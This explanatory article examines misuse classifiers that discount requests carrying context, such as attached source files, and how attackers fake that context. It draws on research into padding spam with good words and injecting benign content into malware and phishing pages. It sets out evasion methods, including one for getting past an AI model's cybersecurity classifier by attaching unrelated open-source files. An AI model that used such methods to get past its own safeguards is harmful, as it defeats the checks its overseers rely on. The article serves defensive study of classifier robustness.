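# Misuse classifiers that weigh context, and attackers who fake the context

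## Why a classifier would use context, and who supplies it

A misuse classifier is an automated system that estimates how likely a request, file or message is to contribute to harm, and flags it when the estimate passes a set limit. Spam filters do this for email, and malware detectors do it for computer files. AI companies now run similar systems alongside their models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes those used with Claude Fable 5, a general-purpose AI model the company launched in June 2026. These smaller AI systems run during a conversation and stop the main model from responding when they detect a potentially harmful cybersecurity task.

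The estimate is usually a number. *Arms Race in Adversarial Malware Detection* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) treats a malware detector as a function that gives each file a score between 0 and 1. If the detector is well calibrated, one can read the score as the probability that the file is malicious. The detector labels the file malicious when the score reaches a threshold, and benign otherwise.

At any threshold, a classifier can flag legitimate items (false positives) and let harmful ones through (false negatives). Moving the threshold trades one kind of error for the other. Lowering a spam filter's threshold, for example, tends to block more spam but also more legitimate mail, as Lowd and Meek (2005) explain in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*. The right threshold depends on how bad each kind of error is, and *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004)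 derives it on that basis. If one missed case of misuse does as much damage as flagging 19 honest users, the classifier should flag anything with a probability of misuse above 5%. Some companies deliberately go lower. Anthropic sets Fable 5's classifiers to block a band of requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin, so that fewer harmful ones get through.

The errors are hard to avoid where a capability is dual use, meaning useful for both legitimate and harmful purposes. A defender who wants to fix security flaws in a codebase and an attacker who wants to exploit them may send the same request to scan it. In its account of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic puts activities such as exploit development and penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses) in a high-risk category. The company writes that context separates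 legitimate from harmful uses in this category: "who is doing the work, and under what authorization?" A classifier that sees only the request cannot answer that question. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) attributes the whole difficulty to current safety systems' lack of trustworthy information about who is asking and why.

### A compiled program and the files around it

Suppose a user gives an AI model a compiled program and asks what it does and where it might fail. A compiled program is in the form a machine runs, which is hard for people to read. Working out the program's logic from that form is called reverse engineering. The program and the request make up the payload, the part of the submission that would do or enable harm if the user meant harm.

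People send such a request for different reasons. A developer may have a crash that appears only in the finished build, and a security analyst may have found a suspicious file on a company laptop. But a thief may want to find a security flaw in somebody else's product, and a malware author may want to know why the malware keeps failing. AI companies differ in what they allow. Anthropic lists malware reverse engineering among the benign uses that Fable 5's classifiers should not block, but prohibits debugging malware. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced a model that can analyse compiled software without its source code, and offered it only to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers.

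Now suppose the user also attaches readable source code, the build files that turn the source into the program, and documentation. Material of this kind is corroborating context: it surrounds the payload and makes a legitimate purpose more likely. The reasoning is simple enough. People mostly resort to reverse engineering because they do not have the source. Somebody attacking another company's closed product seldom has it, and seldom has the scripts that build the product either, whereas the developer has both on the same disk. The files therefore fit a developer better than an intruder, even though none of them states what the user intends. (How much each kind of file can actually prove is a harder matter, since anyone can download the source of an open-source program.)

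### What the context does to the probability

Some arithmetic illustrates how much a classifier gains by counting the files. The numbers are made up to be easy to follow.

Suppose that 1 in 1,000 requests of all kinds is misuse, so a million requests include 1,000 misuse requests and 999,000 legitimate ones. Suppose also that requests to analyse a compiled program make up 20% of the misuse and 0.1% of the legitimate requests. The likelihood ratio, which measures how much more common a piece of evidence is among misuse cases than among legitimate ones, is then 200. There are 200 misuse requests for program analysis and 999 legitimate ones, so the probability that any one of them is misuse is 200 out of 1,199, or about 17%.

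So even a likelihood ratio of 200 leaves five honest users for every attacker. This is because misuse is rare, which people tend to overlook. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, gives a medical example in which a test is 99% accurate and the disease affects 1 person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. Axelsson also considers a small computer installation that produces a million log records a day, of which about 20 are traces of an intrusion. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real.

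With a threshold of 5%, a classifier that ignores the attached files flags all 1,199 requests, because each has a 17% chance of coming from an attacker. This stops all 200 attackers but also turns away 999 honest people. A threshold above 17% would let everyone through. More evidence, such as the attached files, could help the classifier tell the two groups apart.

Suppose that 60% of legitimate users attach source code, build files and documentation, but only 3% of attackers do. These files are then 20 times as common among legitimate users, which gives a likelihood ratio of 0.05 for misuse. Of the requests that include them, 599 are legitimate and 6 are misuse. The probability of misuse falls to about 1%, well under the threshold, so the classifier allows these requests.

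Many classifiers do this sum with logarithms, which turns multiplication into addition. In the simplest kind of spam filter, known as naive Bayes, Lowd and Meek write the score as

log(P(spam) / P(legitimate)) + the sum, over all features, of log(P(feature | spam) / P(feature | legitimate))

and the filter compares the total with a threshold. Each feature thus has a fixed weight, positive if it is more common in spam and negative if it is more common in legitimate mail. In the program example, with natural logarithms, the starting point is −6.9, the type of request adds 5.3, and the attached files add −3.0. The total drops from −1.6 to −4.6, and the 5% threshold sits at −2.9. (The bundle counts here as one piece of evidence. Naive Bayes assumes that features are independent within each class, so a filter that gave source code, build files and documentation a weight each would count much the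 same fact three times, since people who have one usually have the others.)

Guidance for AI models also tells them to weigh context. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, says that a model usually cannot check what users say about themselves, but that unverified reasons can still make a benign or malicious reading more likely. It recommends imagining 1,000 different users who all send the same message and choosing the response that works best as a policy for the whole group. Some tasks are dangerous enough to refuse even if only 1 in 1,000 of those users, or 1 in a million, could use them to cause harm. Others are fine even if most of the senders intend harm, because the possible harm is small or the benefit to everybody else is large. On the numbers above, about 10 of every 1,000 people who sent the compiled program with its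 files attached would be attackers.

### When attackers attach the same files

That figure of 10 reflects how attackers behaved when the data was collected. But once they learn that the files help, they can all attach them, much as spammers learned to pad their messages with words typical of legitimate email.

All 200 harmful requests then carry the files, as do the same 599 honest ones, so the true probability of misuse is 200 out of 799, or about 25%. A classifier that learned its weights from the old data still gives these requests a score of 1% and lets them all pass.

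| | Honest users flagged | Attackers flagged | Honest users passed | Attackers passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier ignores the files | 999 | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| Classifier counts the files, attackers behave as before | 400 | 194 | 599 | 6 |
| Classifier counts the files, every attacker attaches them | 400 | 0 | 599 | 200 |

In the last row, the classifier still turns away the 400 honest users who attached nothing, but it no longer catches any attackers. The discount stops being justified even before all the attackers adapt, because the true probability of harm for requests with files passes 5% once about 16% of the harmful requests carry them.

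Standard machine learning theory does not cover this situation. It assumes that the examples a system learns from and the examples it later classifies come from the same distribution, which Li and colleagues call a strong assumption in malware detection. Methods exist for data that drift over time, but Dalvi and colleagues point out that these methods do not allow the drift to depend on the classifier. Here it does, because attackers attach the files to get past the classifier.

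Retraining on fresh examples would correct the score, provided that somebody finds out which of the passed requests were misuse. But the retrained classifier would score requests with files at 25% and flag them all, while passing all requests without files, so attackers would stop attaching them. If attackers settled into attaching files to half their requests, misuse would make up about 14% of the requests with files and 20% of those without. Both figures are over 5%, so the classifier would again flag all 999 honest users, just as it would without using the files.

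### Who vouches for the context

The weak point in the example is the share of attackers who attach the files, 3%. That share stayed low only while attackers had no reason to raise it, because the files are self-supplied context. This means that the person the classifier is judging provides them, and nobody checks them against an independent source. Context is verified when a source outside that person's control has confirmed it.

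Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, through which security professionals apply for looser safeguards, asks applicants to link to sources that the company can check independently, such as a public registry or a certificate issuer's page. It warns that a screenshot or a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough. A screenshot of a certificate may contain the same information as the issuer's page, but the applicant can edit the screenshot.

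Verification stops attackers from producing the evidence at will, which limits the share of them who have it. According to *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, attackers facing such a system would need legitimate credentials, whereas clever prompting is enough now. Some may still obtain credentials, and a genuine professional may still do harm, so the share never falls to zero.

Whether context counts as independent can depend on whom the classifier is judging. A business that builds a product on an AI model, which Anthropic calls an operator, can give the model standing instructions, for example that it is assisting medical teams in intensive care. Anthropic wants its models to be more willing to share specialist information in that setting. An ordinary user of the product did not write the instructions and cannot change them, so they are independent of the user. But an attacker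 who opens a developer account becomes the operator and can supply the same description.

### Four conditions for an exploitable channel

Self-supplied context does not always open a way past a classifier. It does so when four things are true together:

1. The context lowers the misuse score.
2. The attacker can produce the context.
3. Producing it costs the attacker less than getting past the classifier is worth.
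4. The payload still works with the context in place.

To succeed in the example, the attacker has to lower the score from 17% to 5%. This takes evidence at least 3.8 times as common among honest users as among attackers in the data the classifier learned from. The bundle of files, at 20 times, is well above that. A less suggestive attachment, such as a polite covering note, might not be enough.

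Whether the attacker can produce the context is partly a technical matter. Li and colleagues conclude from the malware literature that whether evasion succeeds in practice depends largely on how freely the attacker can alter the file. Attackers can alter text and files that sit beside a program in almost any way they like, but they can't alter an entry in somebody else's registry as freely.

The comparison of cost and gain comes from Dalvi and colleagues, who model an attacker who looks for the lowest-cost set of changes that will get an item past the classifier, and makes them only if they cost less than the gain. A defence can therefore be worth having even when a determined attacker could beat it, because the disguise may cost most attackers more than they would gain. For the same reason, the defence may fail where attackers stand to gain more.

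An attacker must keep the payload working, which limits how they can change the harmful item. Dalvi and colleagues give the example of a spammer, who will not alter emails so much that they stop selling the product. Li and colleagues note that deleting a permission from an Android app's manifest, the file that has to declare it, causes an error when the app runs. Attackers therefore have good reason to leave the payload alone and add harmless-looking content, a tactic known as benign-feature injection.

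In the running example, an attacker could meet all four conditions in an afternoon by downloading an open-source project and attaching its files to an unrelated compiled program, as long as nobody checked whether the two matched. The attacker would not have to change the payload, but would still need the model to analyse the program. A model that relied on the attached source might describe the open-source project instead.

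## Spam filters and words typical of legitimate email

Email providers faced this problem long before AI companies did. A spammer has to keep the sales pitch (the payload) but can surround it with any words found in legitimate email. Researchers call this a good word attack, and it is the simplest form of benign-feature injection. A 2005 study by Lowd and Meek measured how many added words it takes to get spam past a filter.

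### How a good word cancels evidence of spam

Lowd and Meek attacked two kinds of filter. One was naive Bayes, introduced above. The other was a maximum entropy filter, better known as logistic regression, which likewise adds up a fixed weight for each word:

odds of spam = exp(λ₀ + λ₁x₁ + λ₂x₂ + … + λₙxₙ)

Here xᵢ is 1 if the message contains word i and 0 otherwise, λᵢ is the weight of that word, and λ₀ is a constant. The two filters differ in how they set the weights. Naive Bayes calculates each word's weight separately, whereas maximum entropy training chooses all the weights together so that the filter's predictions fit the labels of the training messages as closely as possible.

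Both filters are vulnerable because they add up weights. Suppose that "mortgage" adds 2 to the score and the name of an office project subtracts 2. A message with both words then scores the same as a message with neither, even though the recipient can still read the mortgage offer. The sum has no lower limit, so a spammer can cancel any amount of evidence of spam by including enough words with negative weights.

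Lowd and Meek trained the filters on 500,000 messages from before May 2004, which Hotmail users had volunteered to label as spam or legitimate. They tested them on 10,000 messages that other users received in the first eight days of May. The filters used almost 290,000 features, mostly words. To compare the filters fairly, Lowd and Meek set each threshold so that the filter wrongly flagged 10% of legitimate mail. That rate is high, though mistakes in the volunteers' labels account for some of it. They also briefly tried 5% and found the filters easier to beat, which makes sense because a threshold that flags less legitimate mail also leaves a spammer with less evidence to offset.

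They then rescaled the weights so that the median blocked spam message scored exactly 1 above the threshold. On this scale, adding words whose weights total −1 gets half of the blocked spam through the filter.

### Guessing the words and testing for them

In a passive attack, the spammer gets no feedback from the filter and has to guess which words are good. The crudest method is to pick words at random from a dictionary. This backfired against both filters, because the average dictionary word made a message look more like spam. Spammers had been padding their messages with random words for some time, and most email was spam by then, so an arbitrary word was more likely to appear in spam than in legitimate email.

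Common English words did better, but it took between 845 and 2,110 of them to get the median message through. These words are also common in spam, so each one does little to make a message look legitimate. The most effective words came from comparing two public sources. Lowd and Meek ranked words by how much more frequent they were in ordinary English than in an archive of recent spam, which is close to how naive Bayes sets its weights. Beating naive Bayes took 112 words from Reuters news articles, and beating the maximum entropy filter took 149 words from Usenet, an early network of discussion groups. The choice of source mattered, since beating the maximum entropy filter with Reuters words took 735 of them.

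In an active attack, the attacker uses test messages instead of guesswork. The attacker starts with a legitimate message that the filter passes and a spam message that it blocks, then removes words from the legitimate message and adds words from the spam, one at a time, until the filter blocks the result. The last two versions differ by a single word and lie on either side of the filter's threshold. The attacker then adds dictionary words, one at a time, to the version that the filter only just blocks, and any word that gets the message through is a good word.

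This method finds good words, but not necessarily the strongest. A longer search ranks them by testing which spam-like words, from weak to strong, each one can outweigh. The table shows how many words it took to get half of the blocked spam through, with the number of test messages in brackets.

| Attack | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Best guesses, no feedback | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
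| First good words found | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Strongest good words | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

When nobody was attacking, the maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes. It was harder to beat by guessing good words but much easier to beat by testing them. The average negative weight was about −0.02 in both filters, so a spammer who guessed gained little from the difference between them. But the maximum entropy filter had more extreme weights. Its strongest good word had a weight of −0.63, compared with −0.13 in naive Bayes, and alone took the median blocked message almost two-thirds of the way to the inbox. Relying heavily on a few words made the filter more accurate on ordinary mail, but also easier to beat for anyone who could find out which words they were.

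Whether the search is worthwhile depends on how much spam it lets the attacker deliver. Lowd and Meek reckon that sending 100,000 test messages is reasonable to get 10 million emails past a filter, but that even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts.

### How practical the attack was

Other early experiments gave mixed results. In 2004, Wittel and Wu, in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, padded a short spam message advertising a spyware remover with common English words, making 1,000 versions for each amount of padding. SpamBayes, a popular naive Bayes filter, easily blocked the original. With 50 added words, it rated 984 of the 1,000 versions "unsure", and with 100 it passed 943 as legitimate. Training it on the original message reduced that number only to 735. But a second filter, CRM114, blocked every version. Its spam scores tended to rise with the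 padding, perhaps because the random words contained sequences that it associated with spam.

John Graham-Cumming, who developed the spam filter POPFile, reviewed the evidence in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006). He noticed that companies selling other kinds of filter warned about Bayesian poisoning, while those selling Bayesian filters played it down. In his own test, adding random words to spam got only 0.04% of it delivered. He also pointed to criticism that Wittel and Wu's emails had very little header information, which most Bayesian filters rely on. He had made an active attack work, but it took 10,000 messages to a single user, each with a hidden image to detect whether the message was opened. Blocking remote images would have stopped it. He concluded that the threat was "real, but either impractical or defeatable".

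Much of the disagreement depends on whether each user has a separate filter. Graham-Cumming quotes the programmer Paul Graham, an early advocate of Bayesian filtering, who argued that the best words are the names of one's friends and the terms one uses at work, which spammers have no way of knowing. That argument applies well to a filter trained on one person's mail, but less well to one that serves a whole organisation or webmail service, like the filters Lowd and Meek trained. Wittel and Wu point out that a spammer with an inside account can test messages against such a filter without using a hidden image. An AI safeguard that visibly blocks requests has much the same weakness, since the sender learns something about the threshold from every refusal.

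### Retraining and other defences

Filters can look for lists of unrelated words, but Lowd and Meek didn't expect this to work for long, because a spammer can search the web for real paragraphs rich in words typical of legitimate email. They also considered making the filter's answers inconsistent on purpose to confuse attackers who test messages against it. But an attacker can repeat each test and average the results, and the inconsistency makes the filter misclassify more of everybody's mail.

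A third option is to limit how much any one word counts. Lowd and Meek retrained the maximum entropy filter with a setting that favours small weights, and attackers then needed 60% to 100% more words. It was still easier to beat than naive Bayes. Even smaller weights might have made it more robust but less accurate on ordinary mail.

Frequent retraining was the only defence they found effective. They split the test messages in two and padded the spam in one half with words from the active attacks, adding only as many as each message needed to get through. They then added that half to the training data, with extra weight, and tested the filters on the other half. Before retraining, naive Bayes blocked 63% or 87% less spam under attack, depending on the word list, and the maximum entropy filter blocked over 99% less. After retraining, both filters blocked about as much spam as they had before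 any attack, whether or not the spam was padded.

This is an impressive recovery, but the spammers in the experiment never searched for new words that would beat the retrained filters. Lowd and Meek "assume (and hope!)" that a filter can be retrained faster than spammers can find new lists. The weaker of their two active searches took only 3,000 to 4,000 test messages, and a spammer can send many of those at once. The defender has to wait for padded spam to arrive, identify it as spam, and update the filter, and a spammer who sends everything in one night may have finished by then.

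People who receive spam can report it, which helps spam filters with the second step. When an AI model helps somebody misuse a program, the only person who sees the answer may be the one who asked for it, who has no reason to report it.

Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge (2008), in *A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks*, confirmed that retraining works, but only if new spam contains the same good words as the training spam. They also found that once the training spam contained 30 or more good words per message, those words began to count as evidence of spam, which could hurt honest senders who use them. Graham-Cumming describes a 2004 experiment by Stern, Mason and Shepherd in which spam padded with common words had this effect. The share of flagged messages that were spam fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another.

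Retraining also does little against a new kind of trick. In *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026) trained text-message filters on spam with altered characters. The filters worked well on similar alterations that were not in the training data, but much less well on letters swapped for lookalikes from other alphabets.

### Judging parts of a message separately

Jorgensen and colleagues wanted a filter that would withstand good words without having seen them in earlier attacks. They proposed dividing each message into parts and flagging the whole message if any part looked like spam. This is multiple-instance learning, in which a system learns from groups of items that have a label for each group but not for each item.

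They tried several ways of dividing a message. The simplest cuts it in half, since spammers usually put their good words at the beginning or the end. Another method, split-term, ignores position and sorts the words into three groups: typical of spam, typical of legitimate mail, and neutral. The filter estimates a probability for each part and multiplies them:

P(message is legitimate) = P(part 1 is legitimate) × P(part 2 is legitimate) × …

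A product of probabilities can't be larger than its smallest factor. If the spam-like words in one part of a message give that part only a 5% chance of being legitimate, the whole message has at most a 5% chance, however many good words the spammer adds to the other parts. In an ordinary filter, the added good words would keep lowering the message's total spam score.

Jorgensen and colleagues sorted 36,674 messages by date, then trained the filters on each batch and tested them on the next. They added as many as 500 good words to half of the spam. The table shows recall, the share of all spam that a filter catches, with thresholds set so that 90% of flagged messages were spam.

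| Filter | Recall, no words added | Recall, 500 words added |
|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 0.984 | 0.500 |
| Support vector machine | 0.984 | 0.531 |
| Logistic regression | 0.986 | 0.567 |
| Message cut in half | 0.972 | 0.673 |
| Split-term | 0.963 | 0.927 |

Only half of the spam had added words, so a recall near 0.5 suggests that the filter caught almost none of the padded messages. Split-term lost very little recall, but it missed slightly more spam in normal conditions. Cutting the message in half helped less, and spammers could defeat it by scattering words typical of legitimate email throughout the pitch, which lowered recall to 0.506.

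A more drastic solution is to ignore good words altogether, which malware researchers have also tried. When Jorgensen and colleagues discarded the neutral and legitimate groups, the attack had no effect, but recall never rose above 0.757. Good words evidently help identify legitimate email, and split-term makes some use of them while limiting how much they can offset signs of spam.

The limit did not protect it against every attacker. In an extreme test, the researchers assumed that the spammer knew the training data and the filter's chosen features, and added every useful good word to every spam message. Recall fell to 0.743 for split-term and 0.057 for logistic regression. They considered all the filters defeated for practical purposes, though few spammers would know this much.

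### Filters in 2025 and 2026

Newer filters than those Lowd and Meek studied share this weakness. In *PhishSigma++*, Shang, Wang and colleagues (2026) padded malicious emails with text from legitimate ones until the legitimate text made up 80% of the body. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of malicious emails that a filter catches with the share of flagged emails that are malicious. A perfect filter scores 1. SpamBayes, the filter that Wittel and Wu had fooled in 2004, fell from 0.967 to 0.024. Two filters built on small language models fell less. One based on DistilBERT dropped from 0.937 to 0.728, and one based on BERT, the larger model from which DistilBERT derives, from 0.858 to 0.685.

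Spam filters miss fewer messages when spammers add less legitimate-looking text. In *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters*, Hotoğlu, Sen and Can (2025) added one legitimate-looking sentence to each spam message. Their DistilBERT filter missed 519 of 3,247 spam messages, up from 162. Their LSTM filter, which reads words in sequence, missed 90, up from 39.

Good words can also carry over from one type of filter to another. Tang and Li (2025), in *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection*, found such words by attacking a support vector machine, then used them against filters built from BERT and GPT-2. These filters missed between 27% and 53% of spam when the words came after the first sentence, all of it when they came at the very start, and hardly more than usual when they came at the end. Tang and Li think that early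 words shape how a language model interprets the rest. But their filters processed only the first 32 word fragments of each email, so words at the start may have pushed the spam past that limit, and words at the end may have fallen beyond it.

Their word lists partly support Paul Graham's argument. For emails from the energy company Enron, many of the best words were names from inside the company, which an outsider might not know. The best words for a mailing list of linguists included "phonetic" and "grammar", which anyone could guess.

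Relying on individual words can also hurt honest users. In *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling*, Hashmi, Patel and Yin (2026) trained a detector for emails that contain hidden instructions to an AI assistant. At first it flagged 65% of a set of harmless texts that contained words typical of such attacks. Adding similar harmless texts to the training data cut this to under 1%, but the detector then did slightly worse on one set of attacks.

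Padding barely affected Shang and colleagues' own detector, lowering its F1 score from 0.968 to 0.958. The detector ignores most of the wording, except for certain cues such as urgent demands. It relies largely on how parts of the email relate to each other, such as whether the sender's domain matches the site that a link leads to. A phisher can rewrite the text freely but still needs the link, and does not control the records that mail servers add along the way.

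The comparison with the language-model filters favors this detector, because Shang and colleagues retrained it on the padded emails but not those filters. A naive Bayes filter that they also retrained is a fairer comparison, and its score still fell from 0.869 to 0.496. They did not test attackers who adapt to the new detector by disguising their links or forging headers.

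## Malware detectors misled by added harmless content

Malware is harder to pad with harmless content than a spam email, because the altered file still has to run. A spam recipient can find the offer and the link even if the padding makes the email read oddly. Program files have a strict internal structure, and Li and colleagues point out that arbitrary changes can leave a file that no longer runs, or one that runs but no longer does any harm. A lower detector score therefore proves little unless someone also checks that the altered file still works, either by hand or in a sandbox, an isolated environment for running suspicious programs.

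Malware is a stricter test of benign-feature injection than spam because the attacker has to keep the payload working. If attackers can still mislead detectors, this requirement does not protect a classifier much.

### Altering the numbers and altering the file

Most malware detectors that use machine learning first convert a file into a list of numbers, called features. Drebin, an Android malware detector from 2014 that researchers still use in many experiments, has a list of permissions, system functions and network addresses. It records a 1 for each one it finds in an app and a 0 for each one it does not. It then adds up the weights of the features it found, much as the spam filters did for words.

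Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, distinguish two ways of attacking such a detector. In a feature-space attack, the attacker looks for a change to the numbers that would make the detector label the file benign. In a problem-space attack, the attacker changes the file itself. The second is harder, because there is usually no way to turn a chosen list of numbers back into a working program. If a file z has features x, and the attacker wants to shift them by δ, then a real change T to the file produces

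features of T(z) = x + δ + η

The extra term η stands for side-effect features, which change only because the file has to remain valid. For example, to add a call to a system function, the attacker also has to add code that prepares its inputs, and that code has its own features. These features may raise or lower the score, and the attacker usually cannot calculate their effect in advance.

Pierazzi and colleagues list four constraints that any problem-space attack has to satisfy:

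1. Available transformations: the attacker can make only certain kinds of change, such as adding code but not removing it.
2. Preserved semantics: the altered file must still do what the original did, which the attacker checks with a set of tests.
3. Plausibility: the file must look genuine to a person who inspects it.
4. Robustness to preprocessing: the changes must survive any automatic clean-up that precedes classification, such as deleting code that never runs.

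They prove that a problem-space attack can succeed only if a feature-space attack exists, but its existence is not enough. Success is guaranteed if the attacker can also change every feature by any amount without side effects, which is roughly true of image pixels but not of software.

In the running example, the attacker attaches files alongside a program. This automatically satisfies the second constraint, because the program doesn't change. The attachments still have to look plausible and remain after any clean-up.

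### A PDF detector that counted too much

*Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier* (Šrndić and Laskov, 2014) describes an attack on PDFRATE, a public website that estimated how likely a PDF file was to be malicious. PDFRATE used 202 features, such as the file's size, the number of fonts and the length of the author's name. Its score was the share of its thousand decision trees that classified the file as malicious.

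Šrndić and Laskov could influence only a third of PDFRATE's features, setting 35 freely and increasing another 33. They took 100 malicious files from PDFRATE's training data, which made the task harder because the detector had already learned from those files. All but three scored 100%. The researchers then added content that PDFRATE counted but PDF readers skipped, so the files behaved as before. A separate analysis service confirmed that all were still malicious.

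In the hardest version of the attack, the attackers knew the features but not the training data or the type of classifier. They trained a substitute detector on files they had collected, worked out how to fool it, and submitted only the resulting files to PDFRATE. The median score fell to about 33%. When the attackers also knew the training data and the algorithm, it fell only slightly further, to about 28%. PDFRATE's developers had not published a threshold, but with a threshold of 50%, at least three-quarters of the files would have passed under every version of the attack except the weakest.

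The side effects kept some features from reaching their targets, but getting close was usually enough to evade the detector. For one file, the targets included an author's name with no characters at all, but also with two lower-case letters, one capital, three digits and five other characters. The resulting file had an author's name of 11 characters, and many of its other features also missed their targets.

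PDFRATE's developers had anticipated a different kind of attack. They simulated an attacker who gave the most informative features values typical of benign files, and this greatly reduced the detector's accuracy. But they changed only the feature values and did not build real files. When Šrndić and Laskov tried to build such files, the attack had little effect, because they could alter only five of the ten most important features and each change disturbed others. The simulation had exaggerated the danger of this attack, and the developers had not tested a different attack that worked on real files.

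The detector's developers had suggested defending it by adding examples of the expected attack to its training data. This worked well against that attack, but the detector's accuracy fell below 10% against Šrndić and Laskov's attack. Training on examples of their attack restored its accuracy. Li and colleagues found a similar pattern across the malware literature, where this kind of training helps only as far as the defender can identify the strongest attack in advance.

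Šrndić and Laskov acknowledge that the content their attack added was trivial to detect for anyone who knew what to look for, so a simple clean-up step might have removed it.

### Two widely used products

PDFRATE was a research system whose developers had publicly described most of its features. *Cracking Classifiers for Evasion* (Liang, Su and colleagues, 2016) tested a filter with far more users, the one Google's Chrome browser used to recognise phishing pages. A phishing page is constrained much as malware is, since it has to load properly and still resemble the bank or shop it imitates.

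The filter was a logistic regression classifier, like the maximum entropy spam filter. It had 2,130 rules and a threshold of 0.5. It ran on each user's computer, so an attacker could study a copy. Google disguised the features with a one-way mathematical function, but Liang and colleagues still fully worked out 84.8% of the rules.

They then collected 100 recent phishing pages and added features typical of legitimate ones. All 100 got past the filter. This took an average of 2.2 added features when they concerned page structure, 2.5 when they concerned web addresses, and 3.7 when they were words or phrases. For many pages, a single addition was enough. Adding six terms to a copy of Chase Bank's login page lowered its score from 0.9986 to 0.2784. On the filter's internal logarithmic scale, the score fell from about 6.6 to −1.0, so each term cancelled an average of about 1.3 points of evidence.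 Removing suspicious features also got every page through, but finding the right ones to remove took a more elaborate search.

Google's servers examined a page more closely only if Chrome's local filter flagged it, so a page that scored low enough to evade the filter also escaped the second check. When a lightweight classifier decides which items a better one examines, evading the first can therefore be enough to evade both.

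Commercial antivirus software has had the same problem. In 2019, researchers at the security firm Skylight Cyber reported that they could get malware past Cylance's machine-learning product by adding text from a popular video game to the files. The method worked on nearly 90% of the 384 malicious files they tested. According to the researchers, the product gave special treatment to certain legitimate programs, including this game, to avoid misclassifying them, and attackers could get the same treatment by copying text from the game. Cylance replied that the bypass was not universal, and it changed the product.

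### Code transplanted from benign apps

Pierazzi and colleagues designed an attack on Android malware detectors to meet all four of their constraints. They copied pieces of working code from benign apps into malicious ones. The attack only added code, and the added code never ran, so the malware behaved as before. They also made it hard for automatic tools to identify and remove the inactive code. To keep the apps plausible, they copied each piece with the surrounding code it needed and let it add at most one new permission, and none that Android classes as dangerous.

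Some pieces of code with a feature typical of benign apps also had features typical of malware, and so raised the score overall. The researchers discarded these pieces before the attack began.

They used about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018, roughly a tenth of them malicious, and attacked two detectors, Drebin and Sec-SVM. Sec-SVM is a hardened version of Drebin that limits the weight of any single feature, so an attacker has to change more features. Lowd and Meek had tried a similar idea with spam filters. In ordinary use, Sec-SVM caught less malware than Drebin, detecting 4,108 of the 5,952 malicious apps in the test data, compared with Drebin's 5,330.

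Every malicious app that the researchers' tool could modify without an error got past both detectors. Inserting the code usually took less than 100 seconds per app and never more than about 33 minutes. Evading Sec-SVM required more added features, as its designers had intended, but this made the attack little harder because one piece of transplanted code can add many features at once. Counting changed features had therefore overstated Sec-SVM's robustness.

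The 100% success rate has several limits. The attacker knew everything about both detectors, including the weights, and the figure leaves out apps on which the tool failed. The researchers installed and started the altered apps on a simulated phone, but did not test everything the apps could do. Both detectors also judged apps without running them. The transplanted code would have done little to fool a system that watched an app's behaviour, because that code never runs.

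### Random additions in a larger test

Drebin is an old detector, and it is generous to assume that an attacker knows all its weights. Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, also tested newer detectors and attackers who knew less. Their data covered 224,965 apps that appeared on Google Play between 2021 and 2024, about a tenth of them malicious. They trained each detector on apps from 2021 and reported results for the 30 months from July 2022 to December 2024. Every month, they updated each detector with the correct labels of 400 new apps, usually those it had classified with the least certainty. This imitates a company whose analysts examine the doubtful cases.

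Five simulated attackers could each add up to 100 fragments of code to a malicious app, choosing from 33,280 that earlier researchers had taken from benign apps. The attackers differed in what they knew and how they chose fragments. The table shows the share of otherwise detected malware that they got past a detector, averaged over the 13 detectors that lacked a monotonicity guarantee, which ensures that added content never lowers the score.

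| Attacker | How it chose what to add | Average evasion |
|---|---|---|
| Blind random | At random from all the fragments | 62.3% |
| Informed random | At random from fragments that add a feature the detector uses | 82.8% |
| AdvDroidZero | By a search guided by the detector's responses | 61.3% |
| EvadeDroid | At random, keeping an addition only if the score fell | 89.5% |
| Full knowledge | The addition that lowers the score most at each step | 96.4% |

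The last attacker used Pierazzi and colleagues' method, and its success is not very surprising. The first row is more worrying. An attacker who knew nothing about a detector's features or weights, and added fragments at random, still got 62% of the malware through on average. The figure ranged from 12% for one detector to 98% for another. Keeping a detector's workings secret evidently gives only limited protection.

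Random additions had failed against Lowd and Meek's spam filters, where words from a dictionary made messages look more like spam. The results probably differ because the fragments here all came from benign apps, and earlier researchers had gathered them to disguise malware. Picking at random from that collection is more like taking words from news articles than from a dictionary.

The blind attacker also had the advantage of stopping as soon as an app passed, which a real attacker would need some way of detecting. It was exempt from the limits that Herzog and colleagues placed on the other attackers to keep the modified apps realistic, which may be why it did slightly better than AdvDroidZero. The researchers chose 100 fragments, a large number, as a stress test.

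A more general caveat is that Herzog and colleagues calculated each fragment's effect from features that earlier researchers had recorded, without rebuilding the apps. Their experiment therefore tested the third and fourth constraints less directly than the 2019 one did. But its timeline was more realistic, because Pierazzi and colleagues mixed apps of different dates in their training and test data.

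Even without an attack, the detectors were not very accurate, with F1 scores from 0.24 to 0.48. This was partly because apps and malware keep changing, and 85% of the distinct features in the test period had never appeared in the training year. The evasion rates count only malware that a detector would otherwise have caught, so these evasions add to the malware it already missed.

### Why newer detectors had the same weakness

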